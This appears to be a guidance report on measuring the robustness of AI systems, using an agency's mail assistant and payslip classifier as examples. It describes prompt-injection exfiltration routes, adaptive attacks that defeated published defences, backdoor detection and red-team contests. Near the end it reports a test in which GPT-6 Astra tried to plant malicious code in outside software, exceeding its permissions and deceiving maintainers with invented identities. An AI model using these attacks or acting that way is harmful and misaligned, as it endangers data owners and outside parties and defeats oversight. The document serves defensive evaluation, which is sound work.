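| Indirect prompt injection | Least privilege, input validation, system monitoring, review of audit records | Any data source outside the agency's control can carry instructions |
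| Excessive agency (more access or freedom to act than the task needs) | Least privilege, least functionality, separation of duties | It is hard to foresee every way in which the freedom could cause harm |
| Unvetted changes to the model | Provenance, supplier reviews, notification agreements | Attackers may have compromised a trusted supplier without its knowledge |
| Denial of service | Denial-of-service protection | Some extra cost or slower service |

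Some controls for indirect prompt injection are more promising than others. Least privilege, giving the assistant only the access its task requires, works whatever the attacker writes. Input validation works well for a date or a reference number because software can reject anything in the wrong format, but an email has no format that separates a claimant's request from an attacker's instruction. The row also assigns every control to the platform and none to the model, although Vassilev and colleagues describe training methods that make models less likely to follow planted instructions. An owner should therefore use SAFE-AI as a starting list.

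SAFE-AI also gives assessors interview questions with expected answers. Assessors can confirm through interviews that a filter exists and that somebody maintains it, but they must attack the filter to measure how often it fails.

ATLAS can help testers plan those attacks. MITRE (2026) used it to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight. The team matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps, and identified the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the main attack on the mail assistant, the hidden text arrives, the model follows it, the query tool opens a case, and data leaves the agency. Testers who record how far each attempt gets can tell the owner which safeguard stopped it. In a separate project, Secure AI, MITRE (2026) has started to build repeatable attack exercises. The first scenarios include prompt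 injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets testers choose the model.

### Wording a failure event

"Indirect prompt injection" is the name of a method, and a test has to look for an outcome. To get from one to the other, the owner can ask what the attacker would gain, where in the system the gain would become visible, and what record would prove it. An owner in a hurry might write:

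> A prompt injection compromises the assistant and sensitive information leaks.

Two assessors could watch the same test and disagree about whether this had happened. Suppose the assistant copies the attacker's instruction into its summary but does nothing else. One assessor might call that a compromise and the other might not. It is also unclear whether a claimant's name is sensitive, or whether an email to the wrong caseworker is a leak. A better version would be:

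> Within 24 hours of the assistant processing a message that contains hidden instructions from an outside sender, at least one item from a case record reaches a recipient outside the agency whom the security plan does not authorise to receive it. An item is a name, reference number, date of birth, payment detail or health detail, in plain or encoded form. Every route counts, including emails, attachments and web requests.

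The words about the recipient are necessary because some case data leaves the agency legitimately. A clinic may receive its own patients' details but nobody else's. The model's vendor receives case data whenever the assistant works on a case, so every such run would count as a failure unless the security plan made an exception.

The event covers every route because an attacker can use any of several. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the ATLAS techniques for agents, describes attacks that hide data inside an apparently legitimate use of a tool, such as sending an email, editing a document or updating a customer record. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which the model puts the stolen data in a request to a web address the attacker controls. A tester who checked only the assistant's sent mail would miss the other routes.

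The 24 hours allow for delay, since an instruction could stay in a case note and take effect only when the assistant next opens the case. The word "reaches" means that the failure occurs only when the data gets to the recipient. If an outgoing filter stops the data, the event has not occurred, but testers should record a near miss because the filter was the only safeguard left.

To observe the event, testers can fill a copy of the database with invented claimants and give each record a unique string of characters. They also set up the outside mailboxes and web server that the hidden text gives as destinations for the data. If a string arrives there, it shows that data has left the agency and which record it came from. Software can search for the strings, including in common encodings, but it will miss a paraphrase, such as a statement that a certain claimant had an operation in March, so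 a person should also read whatever arrives.

To check whether the hidden text was the cause, testers can send the same messages without it, several times each because the model's output varies. If case data still goes to the wrong recipients about as often, the cause is ordinary misdirection, which needs its own failure event and remedy. Other harms also need separate events. For integrity, the event might be that hidden text causes the assistant to forward a claimant's appeal to the wrong office. For availability, it might be that one message stops the assistant from processing other mail for more than ten minutes.

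## Measuring the robustness of classifiers and other predictive models

Besides the mail assistant, the agency uses predictive models such as its spam filter. Suppose it also uses an image classifier that labels claimants' scanned payslips as genuine or altered. The failure event is labelling an altered payslip as genuine, which may lead the agency to pay a benefit it does not owe.

Researchers have studied attacks on image classifiers for over a decade, so the methods for testing these classifiers are more mature than those for testing language models. A classifier outputs a single label, which software can compare with the correct one. Evidence of robustness comes from attack-based tests, which search for inputs that make the model fail, and from certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no such input exists within a defined set.

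### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly whatever an attacker does to them within stated limits. For *n* test inputs *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*,

*RA* = (1/*n*) Σ min 1[*f*(*x′*) = *yᵢ*], with the minimum over all *x′* in *S*(*xᵢ*)

The perturbation set *S*(*x*) contains every version of *x* that the attacker may produce. The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an input scores 0 if the model mislabels any version in its set. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version that averages the model's worst loss in each set, where loss is any measure of error.

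Researchers usually define the set of allowed changes by a maximum distance from the original image. A limit on the L∞ distance applies to each colour value separately, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets the attacker change each pixel more if they change fewer pixels.

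Evaluators cannot test every version of an image, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and under the 8/255 limit each can take up to 17 settings, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions. They therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. Suppose an attack makes the payslip classifier wrong on 400 of 1,000 test images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that figure. If certificates cover 450 of the images the classifier labels correctly, robust accuracy is at least 45%. A vendor that reports only the 60% has given the most favourable value consistent with its evidence. Both bounds describe the 1,000 test images, so a claim about future payslips also needs a confidence bound for sampling error.

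### Running an attack-based evaluation

The evaluators first write down the threat model: what the attacker wants, can change, and knows. For payslips, the only error that matters is accepting a forgery, since a forger gains nothing when the classifier rejects a genuine document. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker fully understands the defence, because designs rarely stay secret. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers that the system draws afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A system that is robust against an attacker with full knowledge is also robust against one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

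Next, testers run strong attacks. Most use the *gradient*, which measures how steeply the model's error rises or falls as each pixel changes. A standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

A single attack may fail because of its settings, so evaluators use several. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four in AutoAttack, a widely used package. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different measures of error. The third looks for the smallest change that gives a different label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly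 all undefended models to below 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers.

The evaluators then check whether the defence has merely made the gradient useless. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. The defence may include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so the gradient changes on every run. Or it may pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. In each case, the inputs that cause failure still exist, and an attacker can find them by other means.

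One warning sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. This should not happen, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Evaluators can also remove the limit on how much an attack may change the image. The attack should then always succeed, and if it doesn't, it is faulty. But passing such checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences hide gradients without showing the five warning signs that researchers had come to treat as a sufficient test.

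Finally, somebody has to attack this particular defence as an adaptive attacker would. If the payslip classifier adds random noise to each scan, for instance, the tester can average the gradient over many runs. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. An assessor should therefore check in the test report which adaptive attacks the team tried, how long it spent on them, and whether anyone besides its builders attacked the defence.

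### Published defences and their later failures

Researchers came to demand all this because so many defences failed after publication. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how, early on, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then examined nine defences from one leading conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

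Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks themselves, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose developers had all attempted such tests. The attack described in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) took only two and a half hours from first reading the code, which was not unusual. In RobustBench's ranking from late 2020, one published defence had an ordinary accuracy of 91.03% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, equal to that of an undefended model.

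Defences have improved since then, though slowly. The most successful kind is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings, the newest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the 8/255 limit, up from about 66% for the leader in late 2020. An attacker who changes each colour value by no more than about 3% of its range can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the images.

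Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. That model labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the 30 defended models averaged 73.12% ordinary accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255. Bunzel estimates that their ordinary accuracy was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended models of the same design.

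A good score against one kind of change may not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose whichever attack worked best, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and RobustBench does not try to standardise them, though it invites outsiders to submit their own. The conclusion about automation may not last. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language-model agents can break published image defences without help. According to *Auto-ART*, agents succeeded four to six times as often on contest-style exercises as on real tasks. Agents have improved since those tests, so an assessor should not assume that only a few experts could mount an adaptive attack.

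### The share of a neighbourhood that fails

Robust accuracy treats a payslip with one dangerous variant in a trillion the same as a payslip with millions of them. *Probabilistic robustness* distinguishes the two by measuring the probability that the model correctly labels an *x′* drawn at random from a neighbourhood of *x*. If 12 of 10,000 random smudges on a payslip change its label, the estimated failure rate is 0.12%. Researchers have begun to standardise the measure, for example in *PRBench* (2025).

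This is the right measure for accidents such as dust on the scanner, provided the random changes resemble real ones. It is weak evidence about attackers, who do not pick inputs at random. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee against attackers if the operator changes the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaces the classifier *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*. To label an image, *g* makes many copies, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel of each copy, runs *f* on them all and returns the most common label.

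Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy of the image *x* the top label, *A*. If an attacker shifts *x* by *δ*, an L2 distance of ‖*δ*‖, the noisy copies shift with it, and *f* may label them *A* less often. The size of the drop depends on *f*, which is too complicated to analyse, so Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that would give *A* least often after the shift, among all those consistent with *p*. They prove that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*, with label *A* on one side and another label on the other.

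The rest is geometry. For that worst *f*, the original image lies a distance *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) inside the boundary, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The shift uses up ‖*δ*‖ of this distance, and the probability of *A* falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*)

As long as this is above one half, *A* remains the most common label. Because Φ(0) = ½, the condition is ‖*δ*‖ < *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). Every other *f* with the same *p* does at least as well, so the result holds whatever the network looks like inside. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound, *p*_low. The certified radius is

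*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*_low)

Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies of a payslip receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, *p*_low is the value at which this result would have a probability of 0.001, so *p*_low = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this is about 3.81, and *R* is about 1.9. No image can get a larger radius with these settings. Using a million copies would raise *R* only to about 2.2, even if all of them received the same label. If only 99% of the 100,000 copies received the top label, *R* would fall to about 1.15. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certificates as many as ten or so could be false.

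On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, so certifying 10,000 images one after another would have taken nearly 13 days. Everyday labelling is much faster, at 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but with so few copies *g* returned no label for 12% of images. An attacker can deliberately cause more missing labels, which would give the agency's staff more payslips to check by hand.

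The certificates apply to *g*, not *f*. If the agency removes the noise to save time, or changes *σ*, they no longer apply to the system it is running. An assessor can check for either change by comparing the settings in the test report with those in the security plan.

### Why a pixel distance may say little about an attacker

If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel of a greyscale scan from black to white changes the scan by a distance of 1. Turning three pixels changes it by √3, or about 1.7, and turning four changes it by 2. The certified radius of 1.9 therefore covers three flipped pixels but not four. Changing a printed 1 into a 7 might flip a hundred pixels, a distance of 10. The radius covers more pixels if each changes less, for example a thousand pixels by about 15 steps out of 255, but a forger has no reason to accept such a limit, because nobody at the agency has the original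 payslip to compare with the forgery.

Harmless changes can also exceed the radius. If a claimant places the page a millimetre further left on the scanner, thousands of pixels change although the document is the same.

Carlini and colleagues accept that these distance limits poorly match real threats, but defend them as a minimum test that a model should pass. A model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who has more freedom, so low robust accuracy can justify refusing to rely on the classifier. High robust accuracy does not show that the classifier stops forgers. To test that, testers need payslips altered by people who are actually trying to get past the check to obtain money.

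Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also object that a certified label may be wrong. A certificate gives only the radius within which the label stays the same. An altered payslip that has fooled the classifier can therefore receive a certificate, and a useless classifier that calls every document genuine would receive certificates for all of them. In a test this does little harm, because the evaluator knows the correct labels and counts only certificates for correctly labelled documents. In live use nobody knows the correct labels, so staff should not treat a large radius as a sign that a payslip is genuine. Cullen and colleagues advise restricting certificates to trusted users, because an attacker could use them to learn where not to search.

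### Formal verification

A smoothing certificate carries a small chance of error because it relies on sampling. Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, aims to prove robustness without that chance of error. In its simplest form, a tool replaces each pixel with the range of values it may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit in the network can reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no change within the allowed pixel ranges can alter the label.

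These ranges soon become too wide because they include combinations of values that cannot occur together. The leading tools use tighter bounds and, if those are inconclusive, split the problem into smaller cases and try again. They may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on image classifiers trained to make their robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, one such network had 83.54% ordinary accuracy. The leading tool proved the network robust on 66.04% of the test images and left 6.58% unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, so its robust accuracy is between about 66% and 73%. For a wider version of the network, the tool proved 60.28% and left 14.33% unresolved, which gives a range of about 60% to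 75%. The wider network has a lower proven score, but it may be the more robust of the two because the ranges overlap.

At 8/255, the best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49%, less than half the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the best model under attack. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap does not measure how far certification understates robustness. It does mean that an agency that requires proof has weaker models to choose from.

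The tools make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the tool in fourth place gave 94 such answers, and an early-stage tool gave 955. An assessor can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can verify. Until then, checking the result with a second tool is a sensible precaution. Rounding is another problem because many tools use exact arithmetic in their analysis, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. A result very close to the boundary between two labels may therefore depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

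Proofs for text classifiers, such as the agency's spam filter, are even more limited. In one of the competition's tests, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and a very small network classifies the list. The proof covers every point in a box that contains the lists for one sentence and a set of its rewordings. It does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

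### Tests for poisoned and backdoored models

Everything so far concerns an attacker who changes the input to a model whose training was not tampered with. If an attacker poisoned the training data to make the model worse in general, an accuracy test on data from a trusted source should reveal it. The same test would miss a backdoor unless the test data contained the trigger. A robustness test could miss it too, because the trigger may lie well outside the perturbation set. For example, if the trigger were a particular logo in the corner of a payslip, a classifier with excellent robust accuracy could still accept every forgery that carried the logo.

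The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* searches for a pattern that makes the model give the same label to many different inputs. A suspiciously small pattern suggests a planted trigger. This method needs far more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's contests, especially as models grew.

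Neither method can prove that a model has no backdoor. Some networks acquire "natural trojans", which are mistaken shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these too, and a tester cannot always distinguish them from sabotage. A detector built for images often fails on text. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance. They consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

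The reliability of a scan result also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of available models have a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of clean models. Only about 8% of flagged models would have a backdoor. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, but it could be worthless if an attacker had tested the backdoor against the same detector. The agency therefore still needs records of where the model and its training data came from.

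### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it establishes | What it costs | What an assessor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-based evaluation | An upper bound on robust accuracy for the stated changes | Computing time for the standard attacks, and hours or more of skilled work for adaptive ones | The model fails on at least this share of test inputs. A good score means little unless skilled adaptive attacks also failed |
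| Random sampling of a neighbourhood | An estimate of the share of nearby inputs that fail | Many runs of the model | The model tolerates accidental changes of this kind at this rate. The result does not cover attackers |
| Randomised smoothing | A lower bound on robust accuracy within an L2 radius, at a stated confidence | About 100,000 runs per certified image, and some ordinary accuracy | The smoothed classifier withstands changes up to that size, if the agency runs it with the tested settings |
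| Formal verification | A proof or a counterexample for one input and a defined set, or no result | Up to 1,000 seconds or more per image, even for fairly small networks | The property holds for the inputs with proofs, if the tool is sound and rounding does not matter. Unresolved inputs count as unproven |
| Backdoor scan | Whether the model shows signs that resemble known backdoors | Access to the weights, plus reference models or heavy computation | A detection calls for investigation. A clean result lowers suspicion but does not replace records of the model's origin |

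## Measuring the robustness of language models and agents

A spam filter or a payslip classifier can fail only by returning a wrong label. The mail assistant can search the case database, write anything and send it anywhere, so testers have to examine what it did over a whole run. Formal methods cannot yet handle models of this size, and nearly all the evidence about robustness comes from attacking the system and counting how often the attacks work. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the failure event.

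### How testers produce the number

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced models. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it studied agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests run in AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank, each with simulated tools. In every scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, and the data it encounters contains an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

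For the mail assistant, the legitimate task would be to forward a message to the right caseworker. The attacker's goal would be to get case data sent to an unauthorised recipient outside the agency, which is the failure event defined earlier. Testers also have to decide how many attempts the attacker gets and who or what judges each run. The judge may be a person, another language model, or ordinary software that checks whether a particular email arrived.

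The attack success rate also depends on what the testers divide by. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Of their roughly 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' main measure was the share of user sessions that ended in a violation, which averaged 12.7%. The rate per target was 100%, because participants got every model to commit every kind of violation. All three figures are correct, so a vendor could truthfully quote only the lowest.

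Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Hidden attacks that sought to breach confidentiality succeeded in 29.8% of sessions. These are the closest to the mail assistant's problem, although the models tested were from early 2025.

An average success rate across different attack goals gives minor and serious failures equal weight, and can obscure how often the serious ones occur. CAISI tested one agent on five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files. The average success rate was 57%. The theft succeeded much less often, while running a malicious program succeeded often and could give the attacker a way into the user's computer. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate rate for each failure event.

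### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The easiest test to run uses a stored collection of known attacks against the system. CAISI first did this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, and the strongest stored attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK testers then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time on the same kind of tasks. To avoid attacks that fitted only a few tasks, the testers developed them on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on the rest. The attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's surroundings.

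The same thing happened to published defences when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to work: gradient-guided search, a language model trained to write better attacks, an evolutionary search over wordings, or human attackers. They checked every successful attack by hand.

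| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording (3 defences) | Extra instructions remind the model what its real task is | Over 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | The model learns to ignore or refuse them | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate detector flags hostile text | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
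| Secret checks (2) | A hidden test shows whether the text has taken control of the model | 95% for one when the attacker knew its design; the other failed every time |

One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the stored AgentDojo attacks, and an adaptive search raised this to 96%. The researchers compare such results with the early history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones.

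These figures show that a defence can be beaten, but they do not measure how much effort a particular attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources, and the search against the filters used each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails the benefits agency gets no such score. However, if the agency uses a filter that anyone can download, the attacker can get the scores by practising on a private copy. The robustness claim should therefore specify whether outsiders can obtain the model or the filter.

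Keeping the design secret would have stopped few of the attacks. Against one of the secret checks, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the check worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

Fixed tests are still useful because they need few resources, can be repeated, and rule out further testing of any system that fails them. Imperfect filters are also useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of a draft NIST guide from January 2026, covers how to choose fixed tests, run them and report the results. It also acknowledges that these tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. A low success rate for stored attacks can support a claim only about those attacks.

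### Human and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded in every scenario. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it. Most agencies will face a much smaller group of attackers.

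Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports a similar outcome from another contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and succeeded against all 13. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* shows that attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and that more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was seldom true.

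Attacks that succeeded against a highly resistant model are a good starting set for testing an agency's own model, if its testers can obtain them. A real attacker can also develop an attack on one vendor's model and use it on another's, so the agency cannot count on noticing a series of failed attempts before one succeeds.

The advantage that people had over automated attacks in 2025 may not last. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test from late that year in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, devising new techniques to do so. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models' safeguards were disabled and the target was a network, not a language model, but the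 same ability to form and test hypotheses would be useful for finding prompt injections. An assessor in 2027 should therefore not accept a report that automated tools found nothing if those tools date from 2025.

Few agencies can recruit 500 attackers. A reasonable programme for the mail assistant would run known attacks, then an automated search against the assistant as configured, then several days of testing by skilled people. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving these testers full details of the defences. The report should state how many hours the testers spent and how they shared what they learned, because the success rate has little meaning otherwise.

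A robustness test can also report how long it took to break the system. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's experts once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, and by late 2025 needed several hours. They still got past every system they tested. An official may find the time a skilled team needed easier to compare with what a likely attacker could do than a percentage.

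### The number of attempts

CAISI repeated attacks on each of its five harmful tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once. About a fifth never did, so some combinations of attack and task were much harder than others. A formula that assumes the same independent chance for every attempt may therefore overstate how much repetition helps an attacker.

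Developers' figures also rise with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives rates at 1 and 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rows below come from different tests, so they show how each rate grows but cannot be used to rank the models.

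| Model and test | First attempt | After more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |

CAISI measured the first row itself. Anthropic published the figures in the other three, including those for its competitor's model.

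The word "attempt" also needs a definition. CAISI repeated each attack to see whether the model's randomness would let it through. A determined person would change the wording after each failure, which is a stronger attack if they get feedback to learn from. An outsider attacking the mail assistant learns that an email worked when case data arrives, and perhaps learns a little from ordinary replies. Testers should give their attackers only that much feedback when they measure the rate for the robustness claim. They should also run a separate test with full feedback to see how much the claim depends on the attacker's limited feedback.

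### The model alone and the model in its system

Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 57.1% after 200 attempts with Anthropic's safeguards, compared with 78.6% without them. In a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, the same model withstood all 200 attempts with no extra safeguards. The environment made more difference than the safeguards, so the coding result alone would have understated the model's vulnerability in the other setting.

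A test of the model can also miss attacks that use ordinary software flaws. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless, because other protections blocked their use. The testers then got past those protections by adding a hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. If separate teams had tested the software and the model, each might have reported only a minor problem.

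The agency needs at least two figures for the mail assistant: one for the complete system, with every filter and permission as it will run, and one for the same system with the filters off. The failure event refers to the first figure. By comparing the two, the official can see how much depends on the filters, which may fail or which the vendor may change. If the vendor will not turn off its own filters for a test, the agency has to rely on the vendor for the second figure.

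### What developers publish

Developers publish some of this evidence in system cards, the documents they release with a new model. In 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published. Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing, with rates for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, for known attacks in a single setting. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark. OpenAI has since published more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat and a higher one for those that arrived through tools and outside content.

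Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has the clearest comparison across developers. It uses the same Gray Swan benchmark for every model and allows 15 attempts. Schneier quotes most of the results, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the result for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
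| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

These figures all come from Anthropic, whose models take the first four places. Anthropic did not write the benchmark, which somewhat reduces the risk of bias, but it chose which results to publish. The table also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

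A tenfold difference on the same test is a good reason to prefer one model to another. But the agency cannot infer that 2.0% of attacks on its mail assistant would succeed, because the benchmark has different tools, goals and attackers. The same card reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is a strong result for a browser agent in Anthropic's own software but very little evidence about email. Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

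### Failures with no attacker

An agent may also exceed its permissions because that is the easiest way to finish its task. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before release, following real incidents in which agents attacked outside systems during security tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

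The agent's task was a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a named target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers tested whether the agent would attack somebody outside the exercise, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software that the target used. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so nobody outside was at risk. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times. They turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block such activity.

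Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. During its attempts, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

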